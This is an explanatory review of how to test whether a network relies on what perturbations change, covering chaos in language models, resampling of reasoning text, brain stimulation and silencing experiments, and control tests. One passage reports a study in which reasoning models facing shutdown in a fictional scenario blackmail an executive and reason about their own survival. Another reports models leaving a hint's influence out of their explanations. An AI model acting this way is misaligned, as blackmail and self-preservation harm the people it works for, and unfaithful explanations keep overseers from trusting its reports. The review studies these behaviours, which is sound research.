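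The effect was largest in models that write long reasoning before they answer. On a competition maths test, the accuracy of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its response to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Accuracy varied by only about 1 point on a larger set of 500 maths problems, since more of the changes cancel out. The variation nearly disappeared with 32-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities in reasoning models, which is consistent with the role of the margin.

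A researcher who runs the original text on one machine and the edited text on another may mistake a change caused by the hardware for an effect of the edit. Using the same set-up for both prevents this, but the edit can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning.

### How a small difference spreads

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed small differences through a transformer's layers and through the text it generated. They first calculated how much each part of a layer stretches a difference.

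Self-attention can stretch a difference. Each attention head gives a token a weighted average of information from other tokens. Averaging alone cannot enlarge a difference in that information, but the difference can also change the attention weights, which can enlarge it, as can the matrices that transform the information. The largest stretching factor was above 1 at every layer for both self-attention and the feed-forward part. The feed-forward part also stretched an average direction in all but the first few layers.

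Normalisation counteracts this growth by shrinking differences in long vectors (section 2). It also removes the part of a difference that points along the vector itself. That part remains in the residual stream, however, because each block adds its output to the unnormalised vector.

With all parts working together, a small difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size. Jaca and colleagues repeated the layer measurements on a second model and got similar results.

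They then added a tiny random change to the numbers that encode the prompt and generated text from both the original and the changed version by greedy decoding. About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first, both versions produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. But a difference remained in the stored activations of the prompt, which attention uses to compute later tokens. Eventually one version produced a different token. The two versions then had different text as input, and the distance jumped to about its maximum.

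The effect of the stored prompt depended on how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never separated. With a very short window, they separated almost at once, because the altered prompt dominated what the model could read. With an intermediate window, they often stayed the same, because identical new tokens pushed the altered prompt out of the window before any token changed. With a long window, the prompt stayed in the window and the texts separated later.

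This pattern explains why Jaca and colleagues could not fit a reliable Lyapunov exponent. The difference fluctuated or shrank and then became large in a single step, so an exponential curve fitted the data poorly. Instead, they counted the tokens until the first change. They call the behaviour chaotic, but without a reliable positive exponent it does not meet the definition in section 1. It looks more like the spiking networks in section 2, where tiny disturbances died out but deleting a single spike made the runs diverge. The results on generated text come from only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

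Longer texts give a difference more chances to reach a near tie. In Du and colleagues' maths test, 41% of TinyLlama's texts, which were limited to 256 tokens, stayed identical. If every text had reached the limit and every token had been equally likely to change, each token would have had about a 0.35% chance of changing. At that rate, a text of 4,000 tokens would stay identical about once in a million attempts. The rate surely varies between models and problems, but long reasoning texts are likely to diverge after almost any disturbance.

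### A loop with measurable exponents

The obstacle to measuring an exponent is the choice of a single token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed it by feeding back an average of all tokens' embeddings (the vectors that encode them as input), weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the previous one, so the model becomes an ordinary repeated map with continuous states. Its derivative is

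(1/T) × covariance of the token embeddings × Jacobian of the network

T is the temperature, and a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across tokens. The covariance measures how widely the likely tokens' embeddings are spread. If only two tokens are possible and their embeddings are the numbers −1 and 1, the variance is 1 when each has a probability of 50%. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.04, so the readout passes on only about a twenty-fifth as much of a small difference. Competition between tokens therefore increases sensitivity here too, but smoothly.

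Jones estimated the largest exponent by running two copies a millionth apart, measuring how much the gap grew at each step, then resetting it. The loop either repeated a fixed phrase or behaved chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a constant vector added to the activations. Chaos appeared in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, though not in every model tested.

Rounding error had the effect expected from the exponents. Jones ran 384 loops of the smallest model twice with 64-bit numbers, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The most probable tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time calculated from their exponents. When Jones kept the batch shapes the same, the two runs of each loop were identical to the last bit.

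This is strong evidence that chaos amplifies meaningless differences in a trained language model, but Jones stresses that ordinary generation, in which the text grows, is a different system. The exponents also had little relation to ordinary performance once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems. A 7-billion-parameter model's ordinary answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made its loop chaotic, but after this adjustment they were 0.15 points more accurate, a difference well within the margin of error.

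Jones also tested how often changing the batch size altered answers to 256 school maths problems. With ordinary greedy reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model changed 2.3% of its answers. A published method that feeds back averaged embeddings changed 21%, but it also solved far fewer problems. Three reasoning models that sampled ordinary tokens changed 10–22%. These three models' answers changed only when at least one of the two runs hit a length limit, and none changed in the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits.

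The 256-token limit on texts in Du and colleagues' maths test may also have contributed to its 19% figure. Length limits are not the whole explanation, because harder problems tend to produce longer texts. When Jones gave one reasoning model a longer limit, 17% of its answers still changed.

### Why one edited run is not enough

Suppose a researcher deletes a sentence from a model's reasoning, lets the model continue and gets a different answer. Reasoning models usually sample their tokens at random, so the answer might have changed without the deletion. If the model reaches the right answer with probability p from that point, two unedited continuations differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). A deletion with no effect would therefore seem to matter in 50% of tests when p is 0.5, and in 37.5% when p is 0.25 or 0.75.

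Greedy decoding removes the random sampling but still doesn't show whether the model relied on the deleted sentence's content. An unedited rerun on the same machine gives the same text, so the deletion did cause the change. But changing only the number format might have changed the text too. Many runs with and without the sentence can answer the question better, because ensemble averages can respond smoothly to an influence even where single runs change abruptly (section 3).

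Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, built such a test. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For a given sentence in a solution, the procedure is:

1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Keep only the text before the sentence, and let the model write a new sentence and finish 100 times.
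3. Discard the runs from step 2 in which the new sentence means much the same as the original, judged by a separate model that compares meanings.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The comparison uses the KL divergence from section 6, with p as the distribution without the original sentence and q as the distribution with it. If 80% of runs are right with the sentence and 50% without it, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

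Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effects on average, ahead of those that did calculations. An older method gave the opposite ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, so it assigns importance to the calculation that produces a result but not to the decision to do that calculation.

One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four, which gives 20, but the right answer is 19 because the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110). In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. In the resampled runs, accuracy rose sharply after this sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

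With 100 runs on each side and accuracies near 50%, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the test can easily miss small effects. The KL divergence is never negative, so chance differences produce a positive score even for a sentence that has no effect. Splitting one set of runs into two halves and comparing them would show how large these chance scores are. The runs discarded in step 3 could serve as another control. They replace the sentence with different words of similar meaning, so they should barely change the distribution of answers if the answers depend on the sentence's meaning rather than its wording.

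Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with another test, in which they stopped later tokens from attending to a sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results of the two tests were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement was expected, because blocking attention is meant to measure a sentence's direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

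### When the model restores what was removed

If a researcher removes an idea from the text, the model may write it again a few sentences later. The final answer then stays the same, so the idea seems unimportant even if the answer depends on it. This resembles the self-repair between attention heads in section 6, but it happens in the text.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured a sentence's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling needed before its meaning no longer reappears. They resampled from the sentence onwards and searched the new text for a close match in meaning. If they found one, they resampled again from there. They then recalculated the sentence's importance using only runs in which no match appeared.

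They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the models' behaviour, with a KL divergence of 0.001–0.003. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had larger effects. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had given all kinds of sentence similar scores.

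The planning result is partly a product of how the refined measure selects runs. It keeps only runs in which a plan to threaten the executive never returns, and these include runs in which the model took another course for any reason. Blackmail will be rarer in those runs even if the removed sentence did little. The survival result is more convincing, because removing sentences about survival had a tiny effect even though the same selection would tend to exaggerate it. Inserting such sentences also changed little. Macar and colleagues caution that such tests examine only the text and cannot rule out a motive that the model does not write down.

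### Edits can also understate reliance

Researchers usually edit generated text with a sentence they wrote themselves, which the model might never have produced at that point. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with replacements that the model generated there. Both kinds expressed, for example, doubt, an ethical concern or the existence of alternatives. To get the model's replacements, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

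The handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences that the same model had written in other contexts all had small and inconsistent effects on the rate of blackmail. The resampled replacements had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions instead of the positions that had seemed most important.

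The immediate reactions differed much less than the final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in the next few words 64.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for resampled ones. The model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. Much of the difference in the final outcome must have arisen later, perhaps because the model returned to its earlier plan after an odd sentence. A large response just after an edit therefore doesn't reliably show how much the edit affects the decision.

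Resampled sentences may also differ from handwritten ones in content. For example, a resampled expression of doubt that fits the context can be more specific than a general handwritten one. The comparison still shows that if a handwritten edit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model does not rely on that kind of thought.

Testing one sentence at a time can also miss influence spread across a text. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected 40 solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the first part of each into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. As they copied more text, the model chose the hinted answer more often, and the rise was usually gradual. Removing any single sentence would have shown little, even though the sentences together carried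 much of the hint's influence.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar difficulty. Its experiments deleted, paraphrased or otherwise replaced one reasoning step at a time and left the rest in place. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on whether the reasoning was sufficient for the answer. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally changed the activations of later steps more than paraphrasing it, but the size of this change did not identify steps with distinct functions.

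### Controls for edits

Recent edit-based tests now include some controls, though for different problems. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) inserts mistakes into models' reasoning in several languages and checks whether the answers change. Most edits were tiny, but some rewrote or cut much of the text, mostly in Swahili and Bengali. These larger edits could make the models seem to rely more on their reasoning in those languages. The analysis therefore grouped cases by how similar the edited text was to the original and compared each case with its group's average. This controls for the size of the edit, but not for how much the answers would vary without one.

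*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for side effects of the editing tool. Its main test changes something in a picture, such as the colour of an object, and checks whether the model's explanation mentions that object. For the control, the same image editor is told to preserve the picture's content. Any change in the model's output on this version comes from traces of the editing.

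*VERS* (2026) uses both a control of equal size and repeated sampling, although it edits activations instead of text. One component describes a reasoning model's activation in words, and the researchers edit the description to express doubt or a wish to continue. Another component turns the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the researchers add the difference between those activations to the model once, between two paragraphs. The control adds a random vector of the same length. The researchers tested 200 places before an ordinary paragraph and 200 before one that began with "Wait", sampling four or eight continuations at each.

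Without any edit, the model expressed doubt next in 8.8% of cases before ordinary paragraphs. The doubt edit raised this rate to 35.1%, but the random vector did not. Before "Wait" paragraphs, the continue edit lowered the rate of doubt to 74.2%, while the random vector left it near its usual level.

Random directions make a weak control because models respond little to them (Section 6). The two meaningful edits are a better control, since the same procedure produced both and they had different effects. At ordinary places, the continue edit slightly lowered the rate of doubt, to 6.5%. If the model had merely been unstable there, both edits should have made doubt more common. When the researchers made the edits stronger, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the test could no longer separate the effect of an edit's meaning from the effect of the disturbance it caused.

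## Stimulation and silencing experiments in brains

When stimulating or silencing part of a brain changes behaviour, neuroscientists also conclude that this part helps to produce the behaviour. But the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, is a recurrent network that seems to amplify small differences. As in an artificial network, a strong response may therefore not show that the brain relies on the part perturbed. The problem is harder in brains because nobody can rerun an animal from an identical state. However, some neuroscientists make a comparison that is rare in work on artificial networks. They compare the effects of silencing an area briefly with the effects of destroying it and waiting for the rest of the brain to settle.

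### One extra spike

London, Roth and colleagues (2010) argued in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* that because the cortex amplifies single spikes so strongly, it probably does not rely on their exact timing. This is nearly the opposite of what Li and colleagues concluded from sensitivity in sentiment networks.

In the barrel cortex of rats, which receives signals from the whiskers, one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced 28 more, there would be 784 at the next stage and about 22,000 at the one after. Cortical activity does not grow like this, so something, presumably inhibition, must limit the total number of spikes. An extra spike can still completely change which neurons fire and when, as deleting a spike did when it pushed Monteforte and Wolf's simulated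 circuit out of its flux tube (section 2).

The argument from this measurement to a conclusion about coding has four steps:

1. Some spikes occur or fail to occur by chance, and the network amplifies these accidents as readily as it amplifies meaningful spikes.
2. By London and colleagues' calculation, the voltage across a neuron's membrane therefore fluctuates by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus.
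3. This noise shifts the moment at which a neuron reaches its firing threshold, unless its input drives the voltage up far and fast.
4. Such large, fast events were very rare in the recordings. The cortex therefore probably uses mainly a rate code, in which the number of spikes over some period carries the information.

The speed in step 3 matters because noise shifts a spike less when the voltage rises faster. If the voltage rises by 1 millivolt per millisecond, noise of 3 millivolts shifts the spike by about 3 milliseconds. At 10 millivolts per millisecond, the shift is only 0.3 milliseconds. Synfire chains, a proposed mechanism in which each group of neurons fires together and sets off the next, would provide such steep rises.

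This is a better use of sensitivity than treating it as a sign of importance, because amplified noise limits which codes can work. The weak point is the assumption that the noise stays equally harmful when a stimulus arrives. Input suppressed chaos in the random networks described in Section 2, and it might do the same in the cortex.

### Precise signals in unstable circuits

A detailed simulation of rat cortex supports that possibility. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*. Their model had 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, and it included random events such as synapses failing to pass on a spike. They saved the complete state of a simulation and resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed more than half as much as they do between unrelated runs.

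To find out how much of this came from chaos, Nolte and colleagues fixed the random numbers and added a single spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect. An extra spike also used up a random number, which changed the chance outcomes of later spikes at the same synapse, so they repeated the test with synapses that involved no chance. The result was similar. When they fed each neuron a fixed recording of its inputs, so that the neurons could no longer affect each other, an extra spike caused only a small, brief disturbance, which showed that the network's feedback was responsible for the divergence.

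These results describe spontaneous activity. When weak input arrived from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, the same chaotic circuit produced spike times reliable to the millisecond, at least briefly. So how strongly a resting circuit amplifies a stray spike is a poor guide to how precisely it can respond to a stimulus.

Recordings from mice are consistent with this. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) trained mice to locate a pole with one whisker and filmed every touch. They recorded from neurons in layer 4, the layer that receives most of the input from the thalamus. Over whole trials, the variance of one neuron's spike count was 7.5 times the mean, which made the neuron look extremely noisy. But much of this variance arose because the mouse touched the pole a different number of times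 in each trial.

Once Hires and colleagues lined up the spikes with the touches, most of the apparent noise disappeared. In the part of layer 4 that serves this whisker, about 71% of spikes fell within windows after touches, though these windows made up only 15% of the time. The variance of the spike count per touch was often as low as it can be for its mean. A neuron that averages 0.3 spikes per touch can only fire whole spikes, so its count must vary, but the variance can be as low as 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the spikes came at random, independent times, the variance would be 0.3.

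Hires and colleagues calculated that the time since a touch could be estimated from the spikes of 200 such neurons to within about 0.55 milliseconds. They built these groups by combining neurons recorded separately, which leaves out any noise that neighbouring neurons share, so a real group might be less precise. The precision did not extend to layer 5, where the touch windows took up 19% of the time and contained only 24% of the spikes, little more than if the spikes had been randomly timed.

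The result shows that a sensitive region can contain precise signals, but not whether the mouse uses that precision. It does not contradict London and colleagues outright, since they allowed for large, fast events and concluded only that the cortex mainly uses a rate code.

### Rats that notice one neuron

If one spike affects so many others, an animal might be able to notice activity in a single neuron. *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex* (Houweling and Brecht, 2008) found that rats sometimes can. Stimulating one neuron in the barrel cortex induced a response in about 5% of trials on average. The effects were weak for neurons that were probably excitatory, and stronger and more variable for those that were probably inhibitory. Reaction times were long and variable.

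An effect this small shows up only across many trials. Suppose a rat responds in 20% of trials without stimulation, by chance, and in 25% of trials with it. The experimenter would need about 560 trials of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

The experiment establishes counterfactual dependence, but it is much weaker evidence about what the rat uses in ordinary life. *What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement*, a lecture abstract on these experiments, explains that the rats had first learned to break an infrared beam with the tongue when electrical pulses activated many neurons in the barrel cortex. Their detection threshold fell over time, so they may have learned to report any unusual activity there. The stimulus was also unusual. It made one neuron fire 10 to 15 spikes, whereas touching a whisker typically makes a responsive neuron fire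 once or not at all, as Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga (2013) point out in *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*.

Vasquez and colleagues also asked how a network can respond to one neuron without being disrupted by its own fluctuations. They simulated networks in which neurons with few incoming connections had many outgoing ones, and vice versa. These networks were more stable than others but could be just as sensitive to stimulation. The size of a response to stimulation can therefore depend on wiring as well as on what the stimulated neuron represents.

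Comparing the effects of stimulating different neurons gives better evidence that the brain uses their activity than showing only that an animal can detect the stimulation. Borst and Houweling (2018) report in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* that the effect of stimulating an excitatory neuron was related to how strongly that neuron responds to whisker touch. There would be no such relation if the cortex amplified every disturbance equally. However, neurons that respond strongly to touch might also be better connected, so the comparison does not fully separate the information a neuron carries from how much the network amplifies its activity.

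Low sensitivity is just as easy to misread. When Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the part of the thalamus that relays whisker signals, rats responded no more often than in trials without stimulation. Yet this region is the main source of touch signals for layer 4 of the cortex. Voigt and colleagues suggest that it spreads information over more neurons. An animal can rely heavily on a group of neurons that works this way and still hardly notice a change in one of them.

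### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

Silencing an area comes closer to testing reliance than stimulating it does, because silencing removes the signal the area was sending. But sudden silencing also disturbs every area that was receiving that signal. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) separates the two effects by comparing temporary silencing with permanent damage.

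Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex, the area of cortex most closely associated with movement. When the researchers silenced part of the motor cortex in five rats with muscimol, a drug that mimics an inhibitory transmitter, performance collapsed, although the drug affected a far smaller volume than the lesions had. The lowest dose disrupted one rat's movements, but ten days after the researchers destroyed the same rat's motor cortex, the rat performed as it had before.

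Briefly stimulating the motor cortex with light also spoiled the lever presses. The same stimulation caused no visible movement when the rats were at rest, so it did not simply force the paw to move.

The experimenters used zebra finches, whose song circuit is better understood, to study what was going wrong. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of song. Finches with permanent damage to Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Finches with muscimol in Nif began to sing within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, so the drug is unlikely to have leaked into HVC.

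Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while they damaged Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, the song and the activity in HVC were abnormal for the first hours, then returned to their earlier form within two or three days. The birds did not have to learn the song again. The exact pattern of activity came back mostly overnight, while the birds were not singing.

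An area can be temporarily necessary without supplying any information. Suppose a neuron in HVC fires when its total input exceeds 1. It gets 0.8 from the rest of HVC when it should fire and 0 when it should not, plus a constant 0.5 from Nif. The totals are 1.3 and 0.5, so the neuron fires at the right times. Silencing Nif lowers the totals to 0.8 and 0, and the neuron never fires. If its threshold then drifts down to 0.5, it fires at the right times again without Nif.

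Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. In the example, replacing Nif's signal with its value from another moment would change nothing, because the value is always 0.5, so there is no reliance on the signal by the measure of Fisher and colleagues in section 1. Setting it to zero ruins performance only because the neuron never normally receives that value. Otchy and colleagues' simulation of HVC was more realistic, with a time-varying input from Nif, but it recovered in much the same way once neurons adjusted their thresholds to restore their usual firing rates.

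The method of disturbance also matters. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond light pulses to the endings of Nif's neurons in HVC left the song of four birds essentially unchanged. A short disturbance at those endings may be too weak to disrupt HVC the way prolonged silencing of Nif does.

Recovery after permanent damage does not prove that the lost part played no role in the behavior, either. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many inhibitory neurons inside HVC disrupted song for 30 to 90 days, after which the birds sang much as they had before. Some of HVC's activity never returned to normal, so the circuit was now producing the song in a different way. These birds had weeks to relearn the song, whereas Otchy and colleagues chose skills that their animals could not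 practise while recovering.

Another area may also take over the lost function. In monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can both drive eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, losing either one causes only temporary problems, while losing both causes lasting ones. As with self-repair in language models (section 6), removing one at a time would make both look dispensable.

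### Silencing parts of decision networks

Artificial networks trained on the same tasks as animals help explain why silencing sometimes has a large effect and sometimes almost none. *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* uses recurrent networks that made perceptual decisions to test the common assumption that the size of a behavioural effect shows how involved the silenced circuit is. The assumption failed in networks complex enough for intact pathways to compensate, and in networks that kept learning while part of them was silenced. Changes in the network's dynamics caused by silencing, such as changes in the stable states it could settle into, did predict the size of the effect.

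A simplified decision network makes the point concrete. Let all its units be identical and excite each other, so that their average activity x settles where

x = tanh(w(1 − q)x)

Here w is the connection strength and q is the fraction of units silenced. When w = 1.5, the intact network has two stable states, x = 0.86 and x = −0.86, which can stand for "left" and "right".

| Units silenced | w(1 − q) | Stable states |
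|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 0.86 and −0.86 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.66 and −0.66 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 0 only |

With 20% of the units silenced, the network can still hold either choice, but noise can flip it from one to the other more easily. With 40% silenced, it cannot hold a decision at all. Every unit contributes equally, so this difference comes from the network's dynamics, not from any special role of the silenced units.

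An earlier preprint of *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* reports that silencing had weaker effects when the computation was spread over the network, and that the effects were easier to detect in reaction times than in choices. They also varied considerably between tasks that the same circuit performed. Networks that could learn during the silencing often recovered much faster than they had originally learned the task.

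Monkeys also compensate for silenced brain areas. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silencing an area called LIP on one side of the brain biased decisions against the opposite side of space. The bias faded over a few hundred trials within a session, and also across sessions on different days. Averaging over all the trials would have underestimated the initial effect.

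Compensation does not always require learning. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) shows that a network with closely balanced excitation and inhibition can compensate for lost neurons immediately, until the loss upsets that balance. In other circuits, compensation depends on a connection to another region. The BRAIN Initiative, a US neuroscience programme, describes experiments on two connected brain regions that plan movements. After researchers cut the connection, a disrupted region could no longer recover, even though the other region was undisturbed.

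Using artificial networks to interpret silencing experiments can mislead, because a network can reproduce recorded activity and still respond wrongly to perturbation. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested this on two simulated circuits with known wiring, in which area B had little or no influence on area A. Silencing B changed the rate of successful trials by 3 percentage points in one circuit and, by design, not at all in the other. A standard recurrent network fitted to the circuits' activity predicted that every trial would succeed after silencing. Networks with more biological constraints made more accurate predictions.

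Perturbation experiments need a matched control even when the model is correct. *History-bearing thalamocortical signals reconstruct and redirect later decisions in a circuit model* (2026) examines how a simulated circuit's past affects its next decision. One test shifted the activity of the circuit's 500 units in a meaningful direction, and a control shifted it equally far in a random direction. In one case the random shift also sharply raised the circuit's sensory output, so a large response could not be attributed to the history signal. The main experiments therefore used smaller shifts, calibrated to leave the circuit's response to the current stimulus intact.

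## How to test and word a claim of reliance

The table separates five claims that a writer might make with the verb "uses", from weakest to strongest, and gives each one a test.

| Claim | Test | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence: the output depends on this site | Change the site and rerun with everything else identical | The site only correlates with the output |
| Specificity: the output responds more to this change than to matched control perturbations | Make equally large changes at the same place that do not carry the information | The network amplifies any change made there |
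| Direction: the response goes the way the content predicts | Insert different contents and check that each moves the output in its own way | The network is sensitive to this change for reasons unrelated to its meaning |
| Loss: performance falls when another normal value replaces the information | Swap in the value from another case and measure errors over many cases | The output responds, but the task does not need the response |
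| Recovery: performance returns when the information does | Corrupt the whole input, then put back the original value at this site alone | The replacement did harm by disrupting the network, not by removing information |

This sequence of tests combines ideas from several sources. The dependence test comes from the interventionist account of causation in section 1. The specificity and direction tests follow *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), which accepts a positive result only if the effect is larger than that of a control without the relevant content and goes in the predicted direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, defines a component as necessary if a behaviour disappears without it, and as sufficient if patching its clean activation into a corrupted run restores the behaviour. The loss and recovery tests adapt these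 definitions, using the real replacement values of Fisher and colleagues instead of plain removal. For generated text, all five tests have to compare many resampled continuations.

In a recovery test, the researcher has to restore one site while the rest of the input stays corrupted. Undoing the whole replacement is not enough, because any deterministic network would then return to its original output. If the replacement had done harm only by clashing with the rest of the network, the restored value would clash too, and performance would not improve.

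Passing a later test does not make an earlier one unnecessary. Removing almost any unit from a chaotic reservoir can ruin its output, so without a control the loss test would make nearly every unit look essential. The recovery test can also fail for a component the network needs. In the circuit from section 6 whose output is 1 only if A and B are both clean, restoring A alone does not recover the output.

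Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching establishes only sufficiency, and that a claim of necessity for a particular prompt requires a model of what stays fixed. That requirement seems too strict for a deterministic network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt without the component. But they are right that researchers have to specify what stays fixed, particularly whether later components could compensate.

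Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how a promising result can fail. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they seldom mentioned it when they explained their answers. To test whether the explanation still used the cue internally, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run. This changed the measured output by 0.194, which establishes dependence. But activations from a run whose cue named a different wrong option changed it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the cue named.

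Another test used a direction in Llama-3.2-3B's activations that predicted the named option almost perfectly. Erasing it had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, but this was reliably more than the effect of erasing random directions with the covariance of real activations. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction to scrambled cue labels by the same procedure. Erasing that direction produced 61–76% of the original direction's effect, above the 50% limit set in advance. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments have not established that the models use the cue, but not that the models ignore it, since they could use it through an untested pathway.

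### Correcting for amplification

In a recurrent network, the expected growth of a small difference can serve as a rough control. In an invented example, a network reads 50 inputs, and its largest Lyapunov exponent on such inputs is 0.1 per step. A researcher changes one input by 0.01, either 45 steps or 5 steps before the output.

| | 45 steps before | 5 steps before |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | 0.90 | 0.049 |
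| Sensitivity (change ÷ 0.01) | 90 | 4.9 |
| Expected amplification factor | e^4.5 ≈ 90 | e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 |
| Sensitivity ÷ amplification factor | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The earlier input's raw effect is 18 times the later input's. After the correction, the earlier input's effect matches what instability predicts for any change of that size, and only the later input has a larger effect than predicted.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.08 instead of 0.1, the factors would be about 37 and 1.5, and the corrected scores 2.5 and 3.3, so both inputs would stand out. Measuring how much matched control perturbations grow at each position is safer, and it also captures short-lived growth that the exponent misses. The researcher should also repeat the test with a smaller perturbation, because a change of 0.90 may already be close to saturation.

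In a stable network the bias can be in the opposite direction. The gradients of Ismail and colleagues' LSTMs, for example, missed early inputs. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reports that an ordinary LSTM's saliency maps identified later informative inputs better than earlier ones, and that a modified training procedure removed this bias. But retraining does not help someone who has to explain the original network. Dividing by the amplification factor requires no retraining, but if the factor is close to zero, the division also magnifies measurement errors.

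Even a perfect correction would not measure reliance, because the score doesn't reflect how much an input normally varies or whether that variation is related to the right answer. Suppose the later input changes only the network's confidence in its answer, while the earlier one is a cue the network has to retain. Replacing the later input with a value from another case might leave accuracy at 90%, while replacing the earlier one lowers it to 50%. The network would then rely only on the earlier input, even though that input has the lower score.

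### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also use a whole network as a control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain locations that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks, which is to run the entire analysis again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. The statistical test is

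p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights to evaluate an attribution method, whereas the aim here is to evaluate a single finding.

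Comparing a network with randomly reinitialised copies of itself can give a very different result from comparing it with chance. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early Google language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, because much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

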